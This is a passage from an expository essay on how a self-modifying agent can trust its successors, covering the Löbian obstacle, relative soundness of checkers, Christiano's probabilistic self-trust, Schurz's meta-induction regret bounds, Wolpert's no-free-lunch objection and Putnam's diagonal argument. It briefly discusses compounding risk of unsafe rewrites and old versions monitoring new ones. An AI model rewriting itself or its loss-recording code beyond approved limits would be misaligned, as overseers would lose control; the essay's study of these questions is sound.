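Some people think the Löbian obstacle comes from asking too much of logic. A proof shows that a statement follows from certain axioms, but whether the statement is true also depends on what its symbols refer to. If the symbol for the north bridge gets its data from a sensor on the south bridge, a valid proof can lead to a false conclusion, and further proofs in T may never reveal the mistake. On this view, every agent that uses T already relies on a belief, held outside T, that T's theorems are true of the world. That belief applies to proofs in T from any source, so an agent that trusts its own proofs has the same reason to trust a successor's.

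This is partly right, because an agent that refused to act on any proof until T had proved itself sound would never act. But the designer still has to decide how the agent uses the outside belief. If the belief doesn't affect the agent's decisions, the agent still can't approve the successor. If the agent uses the belief to approve successors, its decisions depend on T plus a belief in T's soundness. That combination is much like T1, which can prove that T is sound but can't prove its own soundness.

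A defender of this view could reply that the agent and its successor should accept only proofs in T and keep the belief out of those proofs. This works well for an assistant that only supplies proofs. But a successor that must decide whether to build another needs more than T provides, so it faces the same obstacle. Weaver's changed permissions are a more complete answer because they specify what the agent may do.

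Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, argues that a good reasoner doesn't need a proof. It can estimate how useful a successor would be, as it would any other uncertain quantity. If its estimates are as good as a careful person's, it won't predictably overrate or underrate the successor. Christiano thinks that people trust their own reasoning because it has worked, not because of an axiom, and that an agent should treat its own judgments like those of a wise colleague, as evidence that further evidence can overturn. If the agent learns both that it gives a statement Y a probability of 49% and that Y is true, it can change its mind.

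Small risks can add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of being safe, 1,000 rewrites have only about a 37% chance of all being safe. Christiano expects far fewer important changes, since ten improvements of 30% each make a system nearly 14 times as efficient. Ten rewrites with the same risk have about a 99% chance of all being safe. He adds that old versions can monitor new ones at work, and that related changes tend to fail together, which makes it less likely that at least one will fail.

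He also considers the worry that an agent might lack some valid way of reasoning and build successors that lack it too. He replies that an effective reasoner will accept whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions.

Christiano's argument is persuasive for an agent whose estimates are good, but an agent judges its estimates by using P, and the anti-inductor was as confident of its next answer as the inductor. An agent can also be well calibrated overall and still be bad at judging successors. If only ten of its 10,000 forecasts concern successors, it could get all ten wrong with almost no effect on its record. A proof protects the agent even then if it shows that a new checker accepts only what the old one would, because the proof doesn't depend on the agent's forecasting skill. The agent still has to rely on forecasts for changes that no proof covers, which probably include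 most improvements to the transport program.

### Relative and absolute soundness

Checker A's approval of checker B shows that B is sound if A is, which is called relative soundness. Absolute soundness would mean that B proves only truths, with no condition on A. By Gödel's and Löb's theorems, a consistent theory T can't remove this condition by proving its own soundness. A stronger system can prove T sound, as HOL4 did for Milawa, but the conclusion then depends on whether HOL4 is sound.

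An agent can satisfy the relative standard and still reason badly. Suppose its axioms are those of Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, these axioms are consistent if Peano arithmetic is. The agent could correctly prove that a faster checker accepts only what its present one accepts, but after switching it would reach the same false conclusions sooner. Weaver shows that adding assertibility to these axioms makes things worse, because the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other statement is then assertible too, so under the new permissions the agent may take any action that some statement would permit. The extended system is still consistent, so the agent won't find the fault by looking for a contradiction.

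For reasoning that is only usually right, the relative guarantee is weaker still. If P never errs and Q accepts only P's conclusions, Q never errs either. But suppose 90 of P's 100 conclusions are true. If Q accepts only 50 of them, it could accept all ten false ones, which would make it 80% reliable. To be sure of keeping P's reliability, the agent needs a proof that Q reaches the same conclusions as P on the same problems. An agent can often prove this about a faster version of P, but not about a candidate whose appeal is that it reasons differently.

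Evidence about the old reasoning has to come from somewhere else. Davis and Myreen mention that several theorem provers can check one another's work, though very long proofs are hard for the provers to handle. A mistake is less likely to survive in several independently written programs than in one, so their agreement is evidence, but it doesn't amount to a proof.

Observation can also expose a false axiom, but an agent that relies entirely on proof may respond very badly. Suppose the Gödel machine has the axiom that the two sensors on each bridge always agree, and then two of them disagree. The machine can add both readings to a proof as theorems, and they contradict the axiom. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove the target theorem for any rewrite, including one that deletes its route planner. To use the observation safely, it would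 first have to decide whether to drop the axiom or distrust a reading. Its axioms can't settle this, because together with the readings they prove both answers.

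## Combining procedures instead of choosing one

An agent that can't establish whether P or Q is more reliable can run both on every question and average their answers, giving more weight to whichever has done better so far. Over many questions, it will do nearly as well as the better of the two. The idea grew out of an attempt to justify induction.

### Reichenbach's defence of induction

In the 1930s the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted David Hume's conclusion that nobody can show that induction will succeed unless they assume that the world is regular. He tried to show instead that induction will succeed if any method does. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) describes this as a defence of induction's optimality rather than its reliability. An optimal method does at least as well as every alternative, but it doesn't have to be right often, and in a chaotic world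 it may be no better than guessing.

Reichenbach defended the straight rule, which expects the frequency observed so far to continue. If traffic was slow on 60 of 100 rainy days, the rule estimates a long-run frequency of 60%. If the frequency of slow traffic settles towards some limit, the straight rule will eventually find it, and if it doesn't, there is no limit for any method to find.

Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* gives several reasons why this argument fails. Infinitely many other rules would also find the limit, including one that answers "0%" for the first million days and then follows the straight rule. More seriously, events can be predictable without having a limiting frequency. Suppose traffic is slow for one day, clear for two, slow for four, clear for eight, and so on. The share of slow days so far swings between about a third and two thirds forever,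 but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every day correctly.

Reichenbach replied that someone using induction would notice such a successful predictor and expect its success to continue. But he never worked out how one rule could extrapolate both from the traffic and from the track records of its predictors. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz separates these two tasks. He calls learning from the past success of methods "meta-induction", and of the two he defends only meta-induction as optimal.

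### From following the leader to averaging

The simplest kind of meta-induction copies whichever method has the best record so far. This often works, but Schurz points out that the agent's success can fall to zero if methods start doing badly whenever the agent copies them.

An agent that must answer yes or no can't solve this problem by choosing between its methods more cleverly. Suppose it has two methods, "always slow" and "always clear", and each day the traffic is the opposite of what the agent predicts. The agent is never right, although one of its methods is right at least half the time. If it can answer with a number between 0 (clear) and 1 (slow), it can say 0.5 and be off by only 0.5 each day.

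The usual algorithm therefore averages:

1. Give every method a weight of 1.
2. For each question, average the methods' predictions in proportion to their weights, and report the average.
3. When the right answer arrives, work out each method's loss and multiply its weight by e^(−η × loss). Then go on to the next question.

The number η controls how quickly the agent learns. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and be convex, which means that the loss of an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. The distance between the prediction and the truth meets both conditions, as does the square of that distance.

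The agent's regret is how much more it loses than the best single method. With m methods and n questions, and n known in advance, it can set η to √(8 ln m / n). Then, whatever happens,

average regret ≤ √(ln m / (2n)).

For 10 methods and 1,000 questions, this is about 0.034. If the best method loses 0.10 per question on average, the agent loses at most 0.134.

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at m. Let L be the agent's total loss and L* the best method's. At the end, the total weight is at least the best method's own weight, e^(−ηL*). But whenever the agent loses heavily, so do the methods with most of the weight, and the total shrinks. It can be shown that each question multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−η × the agent's loss + η²/8). Putting these facts together gives

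L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + ηn/8,

and the chosen η makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

For an agent that doesn't know the number of questions n in advance, Schurz gives a bound of 1.77 × √(ln m / n), where m is the number of methods. This is about 0.085 for 10 methods and 1,000 questions. The bound grows slowly with the number of methods. When n is known, going from 10 methods to 1,000 raises the bound for 1,000 questions only from 0.034 to 0.059.

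Some measures of loss allow stronger guarantees. One is −ln of the probability that a method gave to what happened. This loss has no upper limit, so the bound above doesn't apply. But Sterkenburg shows that with η = 1 the algorithm's weights are those of a Bayesian who starts out thinking each method equally likely to be right. The Bayesian average gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least 1/m of the probability that the best method gave it, so the total regret never exceeds ln m, which is about 2.3 for ten methods, however many questions there are.

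### Four days with two procedures

Suppose the transport program combines P and Q for 12 days. The formula gives an η of about 0.68, which roughly halves a procedure's weight each time it is wrong. This example halves it exactly to simplify the arithmetic. These are the first four days.

| Day | P | Q | Weights of P and Q | Combined prediction | Traffic | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
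| 1 | slow | clear | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | clear | 0.50 |
| 2 | clear | slow | 0.5 and 1 | 0.67 | slow | 0.33 |
| 3 | slow | clear | 0.25 and 1 | 0.20 | slow | 0.80 |
| 4 | clear | slow | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.67 | slow | 0.33 |

On day 2, for example, the prediction is (0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1)/1.5, or 0.67. By the end of day 4, P has lost 3 points, Q has lost 1 and the combination has lost 1.97. The combination's regret is therefore 0.97, and over all 12 days it can't exceed about 2.04.

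The same method helps with the inductor and the anti-inductor, who each approved of their own rule in a regular world. Suppose an agent uses it to average their predictions over 100 questions. Induction is right 90 times in the regular world, and anti-induction is right 90 times in the contrary world, so the better rule has an average loss of 0.10 in each. With two methods, the bound adds at most 0.059 to that, so the agent's average loss is at most about 0.16 in either world. This defence isn't rule-circular, because the bound is a theorem that doesn't assume the future resembles the past.

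Schurz (2024) answers Hume in two steps in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*. First, the theorem justifies meta-induction without appealing to experience. Meta-induction then justifies ordinary induction about events, because ordinary induction has the better track record so far.

Sterkenburg thinks this comes closer to justifying induction than any earlier argument, but he notes that the best method's record has to be much better than its rivals'. If an agent has 100 methods and the best has ten times the weight of any other, the remaining 99 together still hold about 91% of the weight. They could outvote the best method, and the theorem would then support a prediction that contradicts it.

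### What the guarantee leaves out

The best available method may be poor. If all ten of an agent's methods are wrong on at least 40% of questions, the agent can be wrong just as often and the theorem still holds. Schurz therefore recommends adding meta-induction to a good set of methods, and says that it is always reasonable to look for better ones, though the theorem provides no way to find them.

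The theorem's requirement that losses lie between 0 and 1 also matters when some errors are very serious. If telling a driver to cross a collapsed bridge is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the agent has to divide every loss by 1,000 to use the theorem. For 10 methods and 1,000 questions, the bound is then equivalent to about 34 ordinary mistakes per question, which is useless.

The agent must also be able to see what each method predicts, so Schurz limits his claim to such "accessible" methods. The number of methods, m, must also be finite, because the bound grows with ln m. An agent can include an infinite list by giving later methods smaller starting weights, but the guarantee is then weaker for methods further down the list. Sterkenburg argues that justifying induction requires a guarantee that still holds when new methods are added. Schurz has proved one for cases where the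 number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

The agent also needs feedback to update its weights, so someone has to check whether a road was slow. Sometimes the agent learns only the result of what it did. A program that sends a driver along P's route doesn't find out how long Q's route would have taken. Schurz notes that the agent must then base part of its choice on something other than past success, so that it keeps trying the alternatives, and its regret bound becomes somewhat worse.

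Many decisions can't be averaged. If P recommends the left fork and Q the right, the agent can't drive between them. It can instead choose at random in proportion to the weights, and the bound then applies to its expected loss, as long as the world doesn't react to the random choice. Schurz prefers to use a group of agents whose choices together match the weights as closely as possible. With k agents, this adds at most 1/(2k) to the group's average regret.

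Neither solution helps much with a single irreversible choice, such as overwriting P and deleting every copy of it. With ten methods and one question, the bound is 1.07, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1. Random choice still gives an expected loss, but without later questions, a bad draw can't average out.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert thinks Schurz has claimed too much. His objection uses the no-free-lunch theorems, which *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains with an example about breakfast that also works for traffic. If traffic on each of three days is either slow or clear, there are eight possible histories. Any method that predicts each day from the days before it makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes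 in one. All methods, including anti-induction and "always slow", do equally well on average because each new day is slow in half of the histories that fit the past.

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) argues that the theorems also apply to meta-induction. A rule for weighting other methods still turns past data into a prediction, so across all possible histories it does no better than any other rule. He also compares cross-validation, which picks the method with the fewest errors on data held back for testing, with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method with the most. Under some ways of assigning probabilities to the possible worlds, anti-cross-validation does better than chance and cross-validation does worse.

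Wolpert, who doesn't dispute the regret bound, explains that two methods can have the same average loss and still differ on individual histories. Suppose an agent averages "always slow" and "always clear", halving a method's weight after each error. Across the eight histories, the agent and "always slow" both lose 1.5 points on average, but the agent's losses range only from 1.03 to 1.67, while those of "always slow" range from 0 to 3. Compared with "always slow", the agent is never more than 1.03 points worse but can be 1.97 points better. Wolpert argues that standard Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method on this basis, because under that theory, an agent compares methods by expected loss, and a smaller worst-case loss has no special importance.

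In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) replies that Wolpert's average implicitly gives every history the same probability. Wolpert had denied this, calling the average a mathematical tool and saying that a similar theorem holds if one averages over all the ways of assigning probabilities to histories. Schurz answers that this second average is the same as the first. He seems right, because averaging over every way of dividing probability among the eight histories gives each history a probability of 1/8.

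Giving every history the same probability is a strong assumption. An agent that made it would think slow and clear traffic equally likely tomorrow, even after a thousand slow days. Schurz adds that in the long run this assumption gives a probability of zero to all the worlds in which meta-induction outperforms the methods it dominates. He accepts Wolpert's anti-cross-validation example but points out that the meta-inductive method in it had no access to the competing method's predictions. Given those predictions, its success will approach the competing method's wherever that method is best.

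Part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. Wolpert criticizes Schurz for preferring to treat all frequencies of an event as equally likely, and says that statistical physics contradicts this. Schurz replies that he never proposed it and that meta-induction doesn't depend on any particular starting probabilities.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert has to justify the equal weighting before he can conclude that all methods are equivalent. They defend the weaker conclusion that no data-only method succeeds in every situation where another data-only method would. But many learning algorithms also take a model, a set of hypotheses chosen for the problem, and we can reasonably ask them to do as well as possible relative to that model. The regret bound is similarly relative to a set of methods.

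The theorems give the agent little reason to avoid combining P and Q. Even if every history were equally probable, averaging their forecasts would lose no more than any other method, apart from the extra computation needed to run both procedures. In more regular worlds, averaging reduces the loss the agent would suffer from picking the worse procedure. The theorems also depend on how one measures loss. Under the Brier score, always forecasting 0.5 loses 0.25 per day, while any method that forecasts only 0 or 1 loses 0.5 per day on average across all histories, so cautious forecasts do better even in a world where nothing can be learned.

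Wolpert also has a more practical objection. Scientists consider only a few theories at a time and rarely change them, because updating many theories after every observation would take too much work, so he thinks the regret bounds provide little justification for how science works. He doesn't object to combining methods, and reports that one combination of algorithms for predicting links in networks outperformed 203 alternatives. His objection is weaker for a self-modifying agent, because a program can update its weights with far less effort than a scientific community can revise its theories. But the agent still has to run every procedure in the combination.

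### A successful rival for every program

An agent cannot avoid all these limits by including every possible program in its average. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that rules this out in 1963, while criticizing Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the argument in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

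For any program that predicts whether traffic will be slow, there is a computable traffic pattern that it never learns. Each day, the program sees the full record so far and gives a probability that traffic will be slow. If that probability is more than 0.5, traffic is clear that day, and otherwise it is slow. The program therefore loses at least 0.5 points every day, while a rival that runs a copy of it and reverses its answer is always right. After 1,000 days, the program is at least 500 points behind the rival.

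Traffic in a real city is unlikely to follow such a pattern by accident, but something similar could happen if a traffic controller opened extra lanes whenever the program forecast a jam. The agent could add the reversing rival to its set of methods, but it would then be a different program, with a new rival that reverses its new answers.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that an average over all computable predictors would do nearly as well as each of them. But no program can produce a complete list of those predictors, so the average isn't computable. For the same reason, no program a self-modifying agent could install would be best in every computable environment. Schurz's theorem avoids this problem because it compares the agent only with methods the agent can access.

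### Reaching the truth eventually

Putnam thought that scientists do better than any fixed formula because they invent theories. He described a method that always uses the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually adopt it and never give it up. If the true hypothesis is the 20th proposed, the method switches hypotheses at most 19 times. Sterkenburg replies that this is no advantage over a formula, because once we specify which hypotheses come up and when, the method is a program like any other, and Putnam's own argument applies to it.

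Eventually settling on the truth, called convergence in the limit, is the standard used in formal learning theory, which the philosopher Kevin Kelly helped to develop. It is weaker than the reliability an agent would like. It sets no deadline and doesn't require the agent to know when it has found the truth, so a method that has kept the same hypothesis for ten years may still be about to drop it.

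The standard also doesn't constrain how the agent answers today. The rule that answers "0%" for a million days meets it as well as the straight rule does. A regret bound is more useful here because it limits how far the agent can fall behind the best method in its set after any given number of questions. But low regret doesn't guarantee that the agent ends up with the truth, as convergence does, because all the methods in the set may be bad.

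### Keeping the old procedure running

Sterkenburg points out that Schurz's argument justifies following the most successful method only for now, because another method may do better later. So even when Q has nearly all the weight, the theorem supports using Q's answer to the present question but not deleting P.

Suppose Q is right on 90% of the first 1,000 questions and P on 80%. The city then rebuilds its tram lines, after which Q is right only half the time, while P is still right 80% of the time. An agent that replaced P with Q and kept no copy of P is now right half the time until it finds something better. An agent that averages the two will return to P, but Q's lead of 100 right answers shrinks by only 0.3 per question on average, so the weights take about 333 questions to become equal again. The bound allows this delay because it compares the agent with the best single procedure over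 the whole period, not with an ideal agent that switches at the right moment. The agent could return sooner by giving recent errors more weight than old ones, but it would then need a different guarantee.

The price of this flexibility is that the agent has to run every procedure on every question. If running one procedure costs k per question, averaging m of them is certain to be better than using a particular one alone when that one's average loss exceeds the best procedure's by more than

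√(ln m / (2n)) + (m − 1) × k.

With ten procedures, 1,000 questions and k at 0.002, this comes to about 0.052. Over a million questions the first term almost disappears, but running the procedures still adds 0.018 per question. An agent that expects the procedures to differ by less than that would probably do better to pick one.

The agent can also use fewer resources by storing a procedure that has fallen far behind the others instead of running it. Storage takes little, and the agent can restore the procedure if the current ones start to fail. But the agent doesn't see how a stored procedure would have done, so it should test the procedure on new questions from time to time.

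The regret bound also holds only if the agent keeps correctly running the code that records losses and sets the weights. If it wants to rewrite that code, it is again choosing between an old procedure and a new one.
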